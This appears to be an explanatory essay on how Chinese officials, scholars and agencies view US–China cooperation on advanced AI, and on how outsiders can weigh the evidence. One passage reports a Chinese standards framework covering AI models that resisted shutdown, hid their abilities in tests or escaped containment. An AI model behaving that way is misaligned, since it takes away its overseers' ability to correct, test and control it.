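# Chinese leaders' views on US–China cooperation over advanced AI

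## What would cooperation on advanced AI mean, and who speaks for China?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2023 their governments have discussed, with long breaks, whether to manage the technology's dangers together. Chinese statements on the matter can look contradictory when they concern different things. In May 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced a dialogue between the two governments and said that the two leading AI powers "need to work together" on developing and governing AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. In September the ministry dismissed a call to slow AI development as "fearmongering", according to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the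 Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The call came from Dario Amodei, an American executive at the AI company Anthropic, who also wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China as part of the slowdown.

### Basic terms

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and those that developers expect soon after. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most intellectual work, while superintelligence would far exceed any person in nearly every field. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), however, the US government has officially called all AI "super intelligence" (SI) since September 2026 because President Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. An "SI incident" in a US document may therefore involve ordinary software. The Chinese foreign ministry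 said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "artificial intelligence".

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which then does the same, so progress may speed up. Chinese scientists have worried about this since at least 2021, when Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory and advises the government, co-wrote a paper arguing that the process could end in an "intelligence explosion", with catastrophe as the default result unless people prepared countermeasures. Sheehan describes the paper in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some specialists define it more narrowly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition from the International AI Safety Report that covers only cases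 where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Translation also creates ambiguity. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese document on AI *anquan* may be about runaway systems, hacking or politically sensitive content. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst, notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

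The remaining terms concern commercial competition. Export controls are government limits on selling chips, equipment or technology abroad. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of malicious distillation, and China called the charge "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

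### Four kinds of cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean talking to each other, reducing shared risks, sharing technology and markets, or slowing down together.

Talks are the least demanding form of cooperation. In 2024 a large US delegation met Chinese officials in Switzerland for government talks on AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Both delegations were willing to talk, but the Chinese wanted to discuss access to technology rather than the dangers the Americans had come to discuss.

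Reducing shared risks means taking practical steps against harms that could hit both countries. One example is the channel for communicating about AI-related incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests it would likely be used if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorized access to websites in either country. He says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Neither country would have to give up any capability to take these steps.

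Sharing technology and markets covers trade in chips, access to models and joint research. The Trump administration has levied a "chip tax" on the US company Nvidia's sales of H200-class AI chips to China (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026). Such sales can go ahead without any discussion of safety.

The line between sharing technology and reducing risk is less clear than the two examples suggest. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan points out that learning how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to learning how to build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share techniques that improve safety far more than they improve capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

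Slowing down together, which some US executives call "pacing", would mean both countries deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than they could. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the idea in their September dialogue. Amodei's essay of the same month instead proposed that the United States first protect its lead over China and then use that lead as room to slow down.

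People often accept some of these kinds of cooperation and refuse others. Trump had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, but after the September summit he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, on sharing, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that a coordinated slowdown "might not be the right frame" for Chinese firms and officials, but that the two countries could share cybersecurity practices, work against terrorist misuse and hold low-level technical talks.

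### Three claims inside "requires"

The statement that advanced AI *requires* cooperation is also ambiguous. It may mean that no country can manage the risks alone (the shared-risk claim), that China cannot build the technology without American inputs (the dependence claim), or that restraint works only if both sides practise it (the mutual-restraint claim).

Open-weight models best support the claim that the risks are shared. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A government could police its own companies perfectly and still face attacks that use a model released abroad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that managing such misuse is a shared international interest.

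That falls short of saying that the two governments need an agreement. Sheehan accepts that an AI catastrophe could spill across borders, but argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. On this view, the most important decisions are domestic. Contact between the governments helps each to build safer systems and see what the other is doing, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. Sheehan concedes that this may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. The main question is whether two competent national systems would leave risks that only joint rules could address.

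The dependence claim is about engineering and supply, so a person could settle it without having a view on whether AI is dangerous. American inputs include chips and also models that Chinese laboratories can distil or imitate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind the leader spends less energy, and estimates that China's lag would roughly double if its laboratories could not follow so closely. But a longer lag is only a delay, which is weaker than the "cannot" in the dependence claim. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators go further, arguing that more American curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

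The mutual-restraint claim is based on the idea that the two countries are in a race. Alex Capri, a trade specialist in Singapore quoted by CBS News, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if both held back, but each speeds up for fear that the other will. Amodei accepts a version of this argument, writing in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that any slowdown among democracies can last only as long as the lead of US companies allows, because a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

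ChinaTalk's argument, which is based on China's dependence on American work, counts against this. Suppose Chinese laboratories gain six months of progress by following American models. If US companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, the Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The more China depends on American work, the less a one-sided American delay would reduce the US lead. ChinaTalk is more cautious about limits on computing power or on automated research, which would use up part of that lead.

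Someone can accept one of the three claims and reject the others. A Chinese official could believe that escaped or misused models threaten both countries, but trust domestic chipmakers to replace Nvidia and regard a joint slowdown as a way to freeze China in second place. A Chinese engineer might badly want American chips and think loss of control is science fiction. Each claim also supports a different policy. Shared risk is a reason for an incident channel, dependence is a reason for China to seek chips, and mutual restraint is a reason to negotiate a slowdown. The two governments can hold talks without accepting any of the claims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the 2024 talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier dialogues on climate.

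### Who makes Chinese AI policy, and who voices it

Real political power in China lies with the Communist Party. At its top are Xi Jinping, the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee and the full Politburo, which has 24 members according to Asia Society. They set direction, sometimes after an expert lectures them at a "study session". Gao Wen has led one on AI. Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, led another on strengthening AI development and regulation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*.

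The ministries and regulators below them write nearly all the rules. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* gives the fullest description of who does what, though he warns that outsiders' accounts of disputes over authority between Chinese agencies are in part informed speculation. One can roughly infer from the agencies' roles what each one could promise a foreign government.

| Who | Part in AI policy | What they can commit China to |
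|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and the Politburo | Set direction and approve major decisions | In practice, any of the four kinds of cooperation |
| Foreign ministry | Leads AI diplomacy; its arms control department coordinates AI work across the ministry | Meetings and agreed texts, within limits the leadership sets |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence service; takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities | Probably its own part in exchanges on cyber threats, if leaders approve |
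| Commerce ministry | Handles export controls | Trade rules and licences |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | Testing and registration duties for companies in China |
| TC260, a standards committee under the CAC | Drafts technical standards, including on AI risks | Definitions and test methods |
| Party press | Publicizes and defends official positions | Nothing |
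| State-linked institutes | Test models, do research, advise officials | Their own research and exchanges |
| University scholars | Advise government and join unofficial dialogue | Nothing beyond their own work |
| Companies | Build and release models | Their own conduct, within Chinese law |

Three other agencies matter for any talks. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning body, coordinates AI policy across ministries, though this role is not publicized. The science ministry advises the leadership on where the technology is going, and the industry ministry supports standards and testing. All three were in the 2024 delegation, which the foreign ministry led and which also included the CAC and the Party's foreign affairs commission. Sheehan's list of Chinese participants does not include the commerce ministry, although the Chinese side wanted to discuss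 export controls. By 2026 the senior negotiator was He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member who once ran the NDRC and also deals with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on trade.

The CAC built its system of registration and pre-release testing mainly to keep AI from disrupting China's controls on online content. Over roughly the past two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have also turned their attention to cyberattacks, psychological harm and the practical risks of AI agents. In 2025 TC260 and a cybersecurity centre published a framework of AI risks that includes loss of human control, and TC260 now has a working group on AI *anquan*. But the CAC focuses on domestic matters, and Sheehan knows of no extensive experience there in discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. This is a general problem in the Chinese bureaucracy, where the people best placed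 to engage with Americans often have little power and powerful officials often have little practice or interest in doing so.

Chinese newspapers differ in authority. *People's Daily* is the official paper of the Party's Central Committee, *Global Times* is a nationalistic state outlet, and *China Daily* is written for foreigners. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who saw both sides of the American argument over a slowdown as attempts to contain China. Such an article shows which views the state press will publish, but it doesn't commit any ministry to them.

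Sheehan argues that scholars have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States, because academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and business leaders have less appetite and less freedom to shape public debate. Scholars also conduct much of the unofficial dialogue, meaning talks between scholars and former officials. Tsinghua University has run 13 rounds of one such series with American participants. The latest round included work on what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*.

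Companies can sign their own pledges, as the model developer Zhipu AI did in 2024 when it joined an international set of safety commitments in Seoul. The status of the institutes is less clear. The China AI Safety and Development Association was launched in 2025 as a first attempt at a counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. It groups existing bodies such as the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory. It is formally outside the government, but Sheehan has heard that it answers to the NDRC. He cannot tell whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

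## How do outsiders learn what Chinese leaders think, and how can reports be checked?

Foreigners cannot watch the Politburo discuss AI, so they rely on texts that Chinese officials prepare for publication, what Chinese scholars write and say, and accounts from visitors to China. These sources differ in how close they are to the leaders and how much of them a reader can check.

### Seven kinds of evidence

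The table runs from the strongest evidence of what leaders think to the weakest.

| Evidence | Who controls the wording | What a reader can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' published speeches | The leader and the officials who draft the text | Every word, in Chinese and in translation | Leaders speak to an audience, and others quote them in extracts |
| Readouts | The government or Party body that issues them | The wording, and the other government's version if there is one | The issuer decides what to leave out |
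| Regulations and standards | The agency or committee that drafts them | The text, the dates and whether companies comply | An agency's priorities may not be the leaders' |
| Signed Party commentary | The author and the editors | The leader's original remark, if the author relies on one | Authors stretch a leader's remark to cover new subjects |
| Institute papers | The authors | The argument and its sources | Readers take one author's view for the state's |
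| Remarks in unofficial dialogues | The participants, or the host who writes the summary | Usually only who met, when and on what topic | Participants commit nobody and may tell guests what they hope to hear |
| Second-hand accounts of private talks | The person telling the story | Sometimes the date, the place and who was there | Memory, interpretation and the teller's own interests |

The best single source is Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. State media released the full speech the same day, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). In DigiChina's collection of comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati points out that Xi's fullest earlier remarks on AI came in Politburo study sessions, which outsiders know only from summaries. Arcesati also says the speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific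 to AI.

Readers can have the full text of Xi's speech and still be unsure what he meant. Arcesati is not sure that Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Xi was also speaking to foreign governments that China hopes to lead on AI rules, so some of the language may have been meant for them. Readers can also compare where a subject appears in speeches over the years. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the same collection that Chinese leaders used to put AI safety near the end of a speech or fold it into a list, while Xi gave it a prominent place in July.

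Readouts are less direct evidence of what a leader thinks. The fullest public account of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI is a Xinhua report, and DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* calls its language "carefully crafted". The timing of a session is also evidence. According to ChinaTalk, the Politburo had last held one on AI in 2018, and the obvious reason for another was the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models had drawn the leadership's attention that winter. When two governments meet, each publishes its own readout, and readers can look for points that appear in only one.

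Regulations and standards rank third because agencies and committees write them, and a rule shows what an agency wants companies to do, which may not be what worries Xi. But somebody has to obey them, which isn't true of speeches, so a binding rule can be better evidence of what the Chinese state will make sacrifices for than anything a leader says.

Party commentaries often cite a leader's remarks to lend authority to their own arguments. In October 2026 Xi visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia and cautioned against blind competition in new industries. The following month *Study Times*, which the Central Party School publishes, invoked those remarks in a commentary criticizing local governments that had bought AI chips without assessing demand, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder*. Xi gave the general warning, but the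 commentary added the specific complaint about chips and the warning about computing centres that fail to attract business, so foreign readers would be wrong to attribute those points to him.

Of the first six, unofficial dialogues leave the thinnest public record. After the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger visited Beijing in July 2023, American technology executives and former officials began meeting Chinese counterparts in what became known as the Kissinger Dialogues. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reported that they talked partly about how to protect the world from AI, but did not report who said what. Participants can learn a great deal from such meetings, but everyone else has to rely on what they choose to pass on.

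### Second-hand accounts of private talks

The best-known stories about Chinese leaders and runaway AI have one witness each, though some accounts of closed meetings have several. For example, four people described the 2024 talks in Switzerland to the Los Angeles Times.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, spent three days in China at the end of May 2023, visiting Tesla's Shanghai factory and meeting senior officials. On 12 July, in a live audio conversation with two members of the US Congress, Musk said he had warned China's senior leadership that a digital superintelligence could take power from the Communist Party. "I think that resonated", he said, because no government wants a machine to unseat it. In *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*, Butts also quotes him as saying that Beijing was "definitely interested in working in a cooperative international framework".

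That report cites no Chinese source confirming that Musk gave the warning or how officials took it. Musk did not name the officials, and "resonated" is his interpretation of their reaction. They may have been polite because he was a large investor. In the same conversation, he admitted that he had "some vested interests in China", according to The Washington Times (2023). Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' select committee on China and took part in the talk, doubted that the Party could be a constructive partner even if it took the warning seriously, NBC San Diego reported.

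Musk offered one piece of support that outsiders can check: China was acting on regulation. The CAC did publish the country's first rules on generative AI the next day, but they were poor evidence that anyone in Beijing feared a superintelligence. A year later, The Economist described the regulators of that period as worried mainly about chatbots saying politically incorrect things about the Party.

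Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told a similar story on Jon Stewart's podcast on 9 October 2025. He said he had recently met a member of the Politburo, an engineer who spoke good English and had done postdoctoral work at Imperial College London. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Hinton said this official "really understood" the risk that AI will become more intelligent than people and take over, and that the Chinese leadership grasps it "in a way American politicians don't". He had already praised Chinese officials' understanding to the Financial Times, as Chang and Hsiao reported in *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*.

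The official was very probably Chen Jining, then the Party secretary of Shanghai. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records that Chen met Hinton and other experts on 24 July 2025. Chen sat on the Politburo and holds an engineering doctorate from Imperial College, according to Global Times' *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026). This is close to Hinton's description, except that Hinton mentioned a postdoc rather than a doctorate.

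So a Chinese source confirms the meeting but not Hinton's account of the conversation. In the city's summary, Chen calls AI a strategic priority for Shanghai and hopes to steer it in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", but the summary doesn't mention machines taking over. The city's officials may have left that part out, or Chen may have spoken in general terms that Hinton heard as agreement. Hinton's views were well known, and a well-briefed host would have been aware of them. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) covers the public lecture he gave on the subject at the same conference two days later. Hinton also generalized from one official to the whole leadership.

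On 24 November 2026 state media announced that Chen was under investigation for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws". According to The Straits Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports*, the phrase is a common euphemism for corruption, and such an announcement usually ends the career of an official of Chen's rank. The announcement doesn't connect the case to Chen's views on AI. If Chen was the official Hinton met, the only Politburo member whom a foreign scientist has credited with understanding AI takeover is unlikely to influence policy again.

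The Economist's article of August 2024 mixes public documents with claims that readers cannot verify. It reports that Kissinger warned Xi about catastrophic risks from AI, but cites no Chinese source for this. It also cites the official report of a Central Committee meeting in July 2024, which is publicly available and listed AI risks beside biohazards and natural disasters. Finally, it quotes a study guide for Party officials that told them to give up growth that sacrifices safety. The guide is a Party text, so it confirms that the Party taught this to its officials. However, the article names no source for its statement that Xi "is said to have personally edited" the guide, although its case about Xi's own thinking relies on that claim.

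The article described a split in China's elite between scientists who fear AI and officials who fear falling behind America. Xi's view would settle the matter but had not yet done so. People who cite only the headline leave out this split and the fact that the article did not conclude that Xi was a "doomer", meaning someone who thinks unchecked AI threatens humanity's existence.

### The two meanings of *anquan*

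The Economist also took the July 2024 report's call for monitoring AI safety to refer to AI's potential to endanger humans. The Chinese word, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security", so this reading is possible but not certain.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, gives an example of how translating *anquan* only as "safety" can mislead. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* that included testing their models. Some Western researchers took it as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agreed about catastrophic risks. Three months later the CAC issued testing standards to which ten of the signatories had contributed. The standards require each developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values",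 such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. In one set of sample questions, sold as a supplement to the standards, an approved model has to recognize that advocating human rights can threaten state power.

Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave a stock answer about the government's work to preserve ethnic cultures, and the third listed some programmes but also praised official ones. The companies behind all three had signed the pledge or helped draft the standards. So a model could pass China's *anquan* tests without anyone checking whether it would resist being switched off.

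Translating *anquan* only as "security" causes the opposite mistake. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 published a new version of its AI *anquan* framework. It warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and it covers reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests or escaped the systems meant to contain them. A reader who saw "security framework" on the cover might expect a document about hackers and censorship, and miss the clearest official Chinese discussion of losing control of AI.

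Official translators render *anquan* as both "security" and "safety". The foreign ministry's 2023 English text refers to AI "development, security, and governance", and its 2025 text to a "safety governance framework". The Gansu provincial government's official English summary of Xi's July 2026 speech, *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good*, uses "secure and controllable", and both adjectives are ambiguous. It helps to read the Chinese alongside the English, as in the newsletter Sinocism's bilingual edition of the speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The surrounding words usually make the meaning clear. *Anquan* refers to political control when it appears next to "core socialist values", and to preventing runaway AI when it appears next to shutdown and containment.

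### Favourable quotations, and scholars mistaken for the state

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, keeps a list of encouraging Chinese statements called *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The October version has 13 entries and a footnote for each quotation. MIRI presents the statements as showing a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI".

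The quotations are real, but they come from sources with very different authority. Four entries concern Xi, the premier or a vice premier. Two come from the foreign ministry and China's ambassador to the United Nations, and one comes from TC260. One is an international declaration that China signed, and another concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association. The remaining four give scholars' views. One scientist, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears in four of the 13 entries.

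MIRI's list includes the lines from Xi's July speech about loss of control and a global governance framework, but it omits another part of the speech. Xi also attacked the "overstretching" of national security, a complaint about American-led technology restrictions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Readers need both passages to see what kind of cooperation Xi was offering. MIRI's July version introduced the quotation as a warning that "AI could escape human control". MIRI had removed that description by October, leaving readers to judge Xi's words for themselves.

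Colville's 2025 criticism was aimed at Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, not at MIRI. It is a little unfair to Sheehan, whose 2024 article, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, already noted that Beijing's concerns "remain tied up in geopolitical competition". Applied to MIRI's list, the criticism is partly right. Several entries use "safety" or "security" without asking which risks the speaker had in mind, and the list omits the political testing that Chinese developers must do before a launch. But Colville was selective too. Rules for public chatbots naturally focus on what chatbots say, and Colville grants that some of the 31 risks match international standards. MIRI also quotes the 2026 TC260 framework, which clearly concerns AI that people cannot control.

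MIRI's list still shows that Chinese officials at every level have talked about AI escaping control and have called for international rules, often under the United Nations. It can't show how much weight they give these concerns against growth, political control or catching up with America, because MIRI collected only statements on one side. Someone could compile an opposite list just as honestly, starting with the science minister Yin Hejun, who wrote in 2024 that development was China's greatest source of security, and Zhu Songchun, a Party adviser who compared AI to the Mao-era nuclear weapons programme. Both examples are in the Economist article.

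Readers can most easily mistake a scholar's view for the state's when the scholar speaks in an official setting. In July 2023, Yi Zeng and Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, both addressed the UN Security Council, but only Zhang spoke for China. Zeng told the council that AI might cause human extinction. Zhang's warning was milder. In the remarks that MIRI quotes, he compared AI to "a runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to press a stop button, but he did not mention extinction.

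Even scholars at the same institute can disagree. MIRI quotes Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), who argued in 2025 for US–China trust in order to "address the existential risks of AI". A CISS paper treats American talk of "existential risks" as a strategic choice of words that makes US technology companies look indispensable to controlling the danger. Neither text is government policy, but scholars' writing may hint at future policy because officials draw on it. The newsletter writer logogram makes this case in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, arguing that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi's pronouncements.

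### Did Xi like the name "super intelligence"?

A small dispute from September 2026 shows how an outsider can check a claim about what a Chinese leader thinks. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法* reports that on 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the term "artificial intelligence" undersold the technology and that he hoped other countries would also adopt "super intelligence". Two days later Xi spoke at the White House and, in the English transcript, said "AI". EdexLive's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping place superintelligence and human control over AI* carried the remarks.

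After their talks, Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Taken literally, the post describes only Trump's impression. Xi might have smiled or said something courteous through an interpreter.

The claim became stronger as it was repeated over about a day. On 25 September a news site ran the headline *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI*. Late that night, Washington time, the White House posted its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times reported, citing the fact sheet, that the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than AI. Mint's website then carried an automated summary saying the name "reflects both leaders' views",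 although the article below it contained only Trump's post and a guarded Chinese reply.

An unnamed foreign ministry spokesperson gave that reply on 26 September. The Party journal Qiushi reproduced the Chinese text in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson confirmed that the presidents had discussed AI in depth. On the name, the spokesperson said China "attaches importance to" the US position and "respects" the US wording (尊重美方的提法). The spokesperson added that all parties can talk further and "seek consensus", since the technology is still developing.

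The reply is careful. It attributes the new wording to the American side, without mentioning Xi's opinion of the name or promising that China will use it. It also doesn't contradict Trump. Doing so would have embarrassed the host of a visit that both governments were calling a success. The closing invitation to seek consensus would be odd if the presidents had already reached one.

China's own wording is stronger evidence of what Xi agreed to. 許, in *美國使用｢超級智能｣代替｢人工智能｣ 外交部：尊重美方提法*, compared the White House's claim that Xi agreed to use the term "superintelligence" with the eight points of consensus that Xinhua published. Those points include an "artificial intelligence" dialogue and a channel for "artificial intelligence" incidents. If Xi had agreed to change the name, the officials who drafted the Chinese text would almost certainly have changed it too. Trump's impression that Xi liked the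 term may have been right, but politeness and liking can look the same in a meeting. The White House's claim is stronger than that impression, and it doesn't fit the Chinese documents.

English translations also differed. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) kept "super intelligence" as two words. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* made it one word, which changes the meaning. This is an easy mistake because Chinese writers use the same four characters, 超级智能, for both. A Chinese text that mentions 超级智能 after September 2026 may mean a hypothetical machine that outthinks everyone, or just AI under Washington's term for it.

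### Why friendly words prove little

Suppose an observer is 50 percent sure (an invented figure) that Chinese leaders sincerely believe AI could escape human control. If a leader then gives a speech saying it could, how much the observer's confidence should rise depends on how likely the speech would have been if the leaders did not believe it.

Sincere leaders would very probably give such a speech, say with a 90 percent chance. Leaders who didn't believe it might well give it too, say with a 70 percent chance, because it is easy to give and pleases foreign audiences. If 50 of 100 cases involved sincere leaders, the speech would be given in 45 of those cases and in 35 of the other 50. Sincere leaders would then account for 45 of the 80 speeches, so hearing the speech should raise an observer's estimate that the leaders are sincere only slightly, from 50 to 56 percent.

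Leaders' sincerity is easier to judge from an act that requires a sacrifice. Suppose the government orders its best laboratories to hold back new models for months of loss-of-control tests, even though this would put China further behind America. Even sincere leaders might not go that far, so assume a 40 percent chance that they would. Leaders who thought the danger imaginary would have little reason to do it, so assume 10 percent for them. In 100 cases, half of them with sincere leaders, the order would then come in 20 of the sincere cases and 5 of the others. Seeing the order would therefore raise confidence that the leaders are sincere from 50 percent to 20 out of 25, or 80 percent.

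| Evidence | Chance if leaders believe it | Chance if they do not | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly statement | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Costly act | 40% | 10% | 80% |

On these numbers, it would take six independent statements to provide as much information as one such act. Chinese officials' statements are rarely independent, since ministries and state media repeat phrases that the leadership has approved. A list of a dozen similar quotations may therefore contain little more information than the first two or three.

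The observer would learn more from silence than from the speech. Suppose leaders who believed in the danger would speak about it nine times out of ten. The observer's confidence that the leaders believe in the danger would then fall from 50 to 25 percent if they said nothing.

An act counts for this much only if leaders had no other good reason for it. In July 2026 the media reported that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, which would make Chinese companies lose users abroad. Arcesati could not tell whether the idea came from worry about how AI might behave or from a wish to keep know-how from foreigners. If leaders who feared loss of control had a 40 percent chance of imposing such limits, and leaders who only wanted to protect know-how had a 30 percent chance, the observer's confidence would rise only to 57 percent, about as far as after a speech.

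## Does official Chinese policy treat the United States as a necessary partner?

Chinese officials describe international cooperation on AI as necessary, but in most of their policy texts this means cooperation among "all countries" through the United Nations. The texts from 2023 to 2025 mainly portray the United States, without naming it, as a country that obstructs others. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the foreign ministry and the Party press also began to call the United States a partner.

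The foreign ministry came closest to saying that AI *requires* cooperation when its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 15 September 2026 that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). His statement is an official version of the shared-risk claim. Guo was answering questions about warnings from American AI experts, but he called on all countries to build a framework together, with the UN in the main role.

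Guo's position implies that American participation is necessary, because a global framework would do little about the most powerful systems if it left out the country whose companies build most of them. But Chinese officials don't draw that conclusion in their policy texts, and China has begun to build international institutions that can operate without the United States.

### The policy texts from 2023 to 2026

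| Date | Text | What it asks for | From whom | Does it name the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun at the UN Security Council | Risk warnings, a way to stop AI, equal access to the technology | The international community | No, only "a certain developed country" |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Equal rights to develop AI, open-source technology, a UN-based institution | All countries | No |
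| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | Robust rules in place of reckless competition | All countries, under the UN | Not in his quoted remarks |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Domestic chips and software, then global rules | Chinese institutions, then "all parties" | No |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan and Li Qiang's speech | A shared safety framework and a new cooperation body | All countries, especially developing ones | No |
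| January 2026, published in June | Xi on future industries | Monitoring and emergency response, jointly written standards | Party officials, then "all parties" | No |
| 1 June 2026 | *People's Daily* commentary | Joint work on AI and an end to technology curbs | The United States | Yes, as a partner and as an obstacle |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | Human control, open source, a UN-centred framework | All countries, especially developing ones | Only as the site of a 1956 workshop |

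Zhang Jun warned the Security Council in 2023 that AI could become a runaway horse. According to the South China Morning Post, he also accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technology in pursuit of "technological hegemony". He plainly meant the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

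Three months later Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Chinese diplomats still cite as the basis of their work on AI. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described governing AI as a task that all countries share. It wanted every country to have an equal right to develop AI, whatever its social system, and called for countries to share knowledge and release AI technology on open-source terms. It also opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual phrase for sanctions and export controls imposed without UN approval.

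Fu Cong, who succeeded Zhang at the UN, made the same objection in December 2024. He told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI, and he opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024).

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest to the mutual-restraint claim. In remarks that MIRI quotes, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. He was blaming the race itself, in which China is one of the two main competitors. He proposed that all countries discuss a set of rules under the UN. He didn't suggest in those remarks that the United States and China should make a deal first, or that anyone should slow down.

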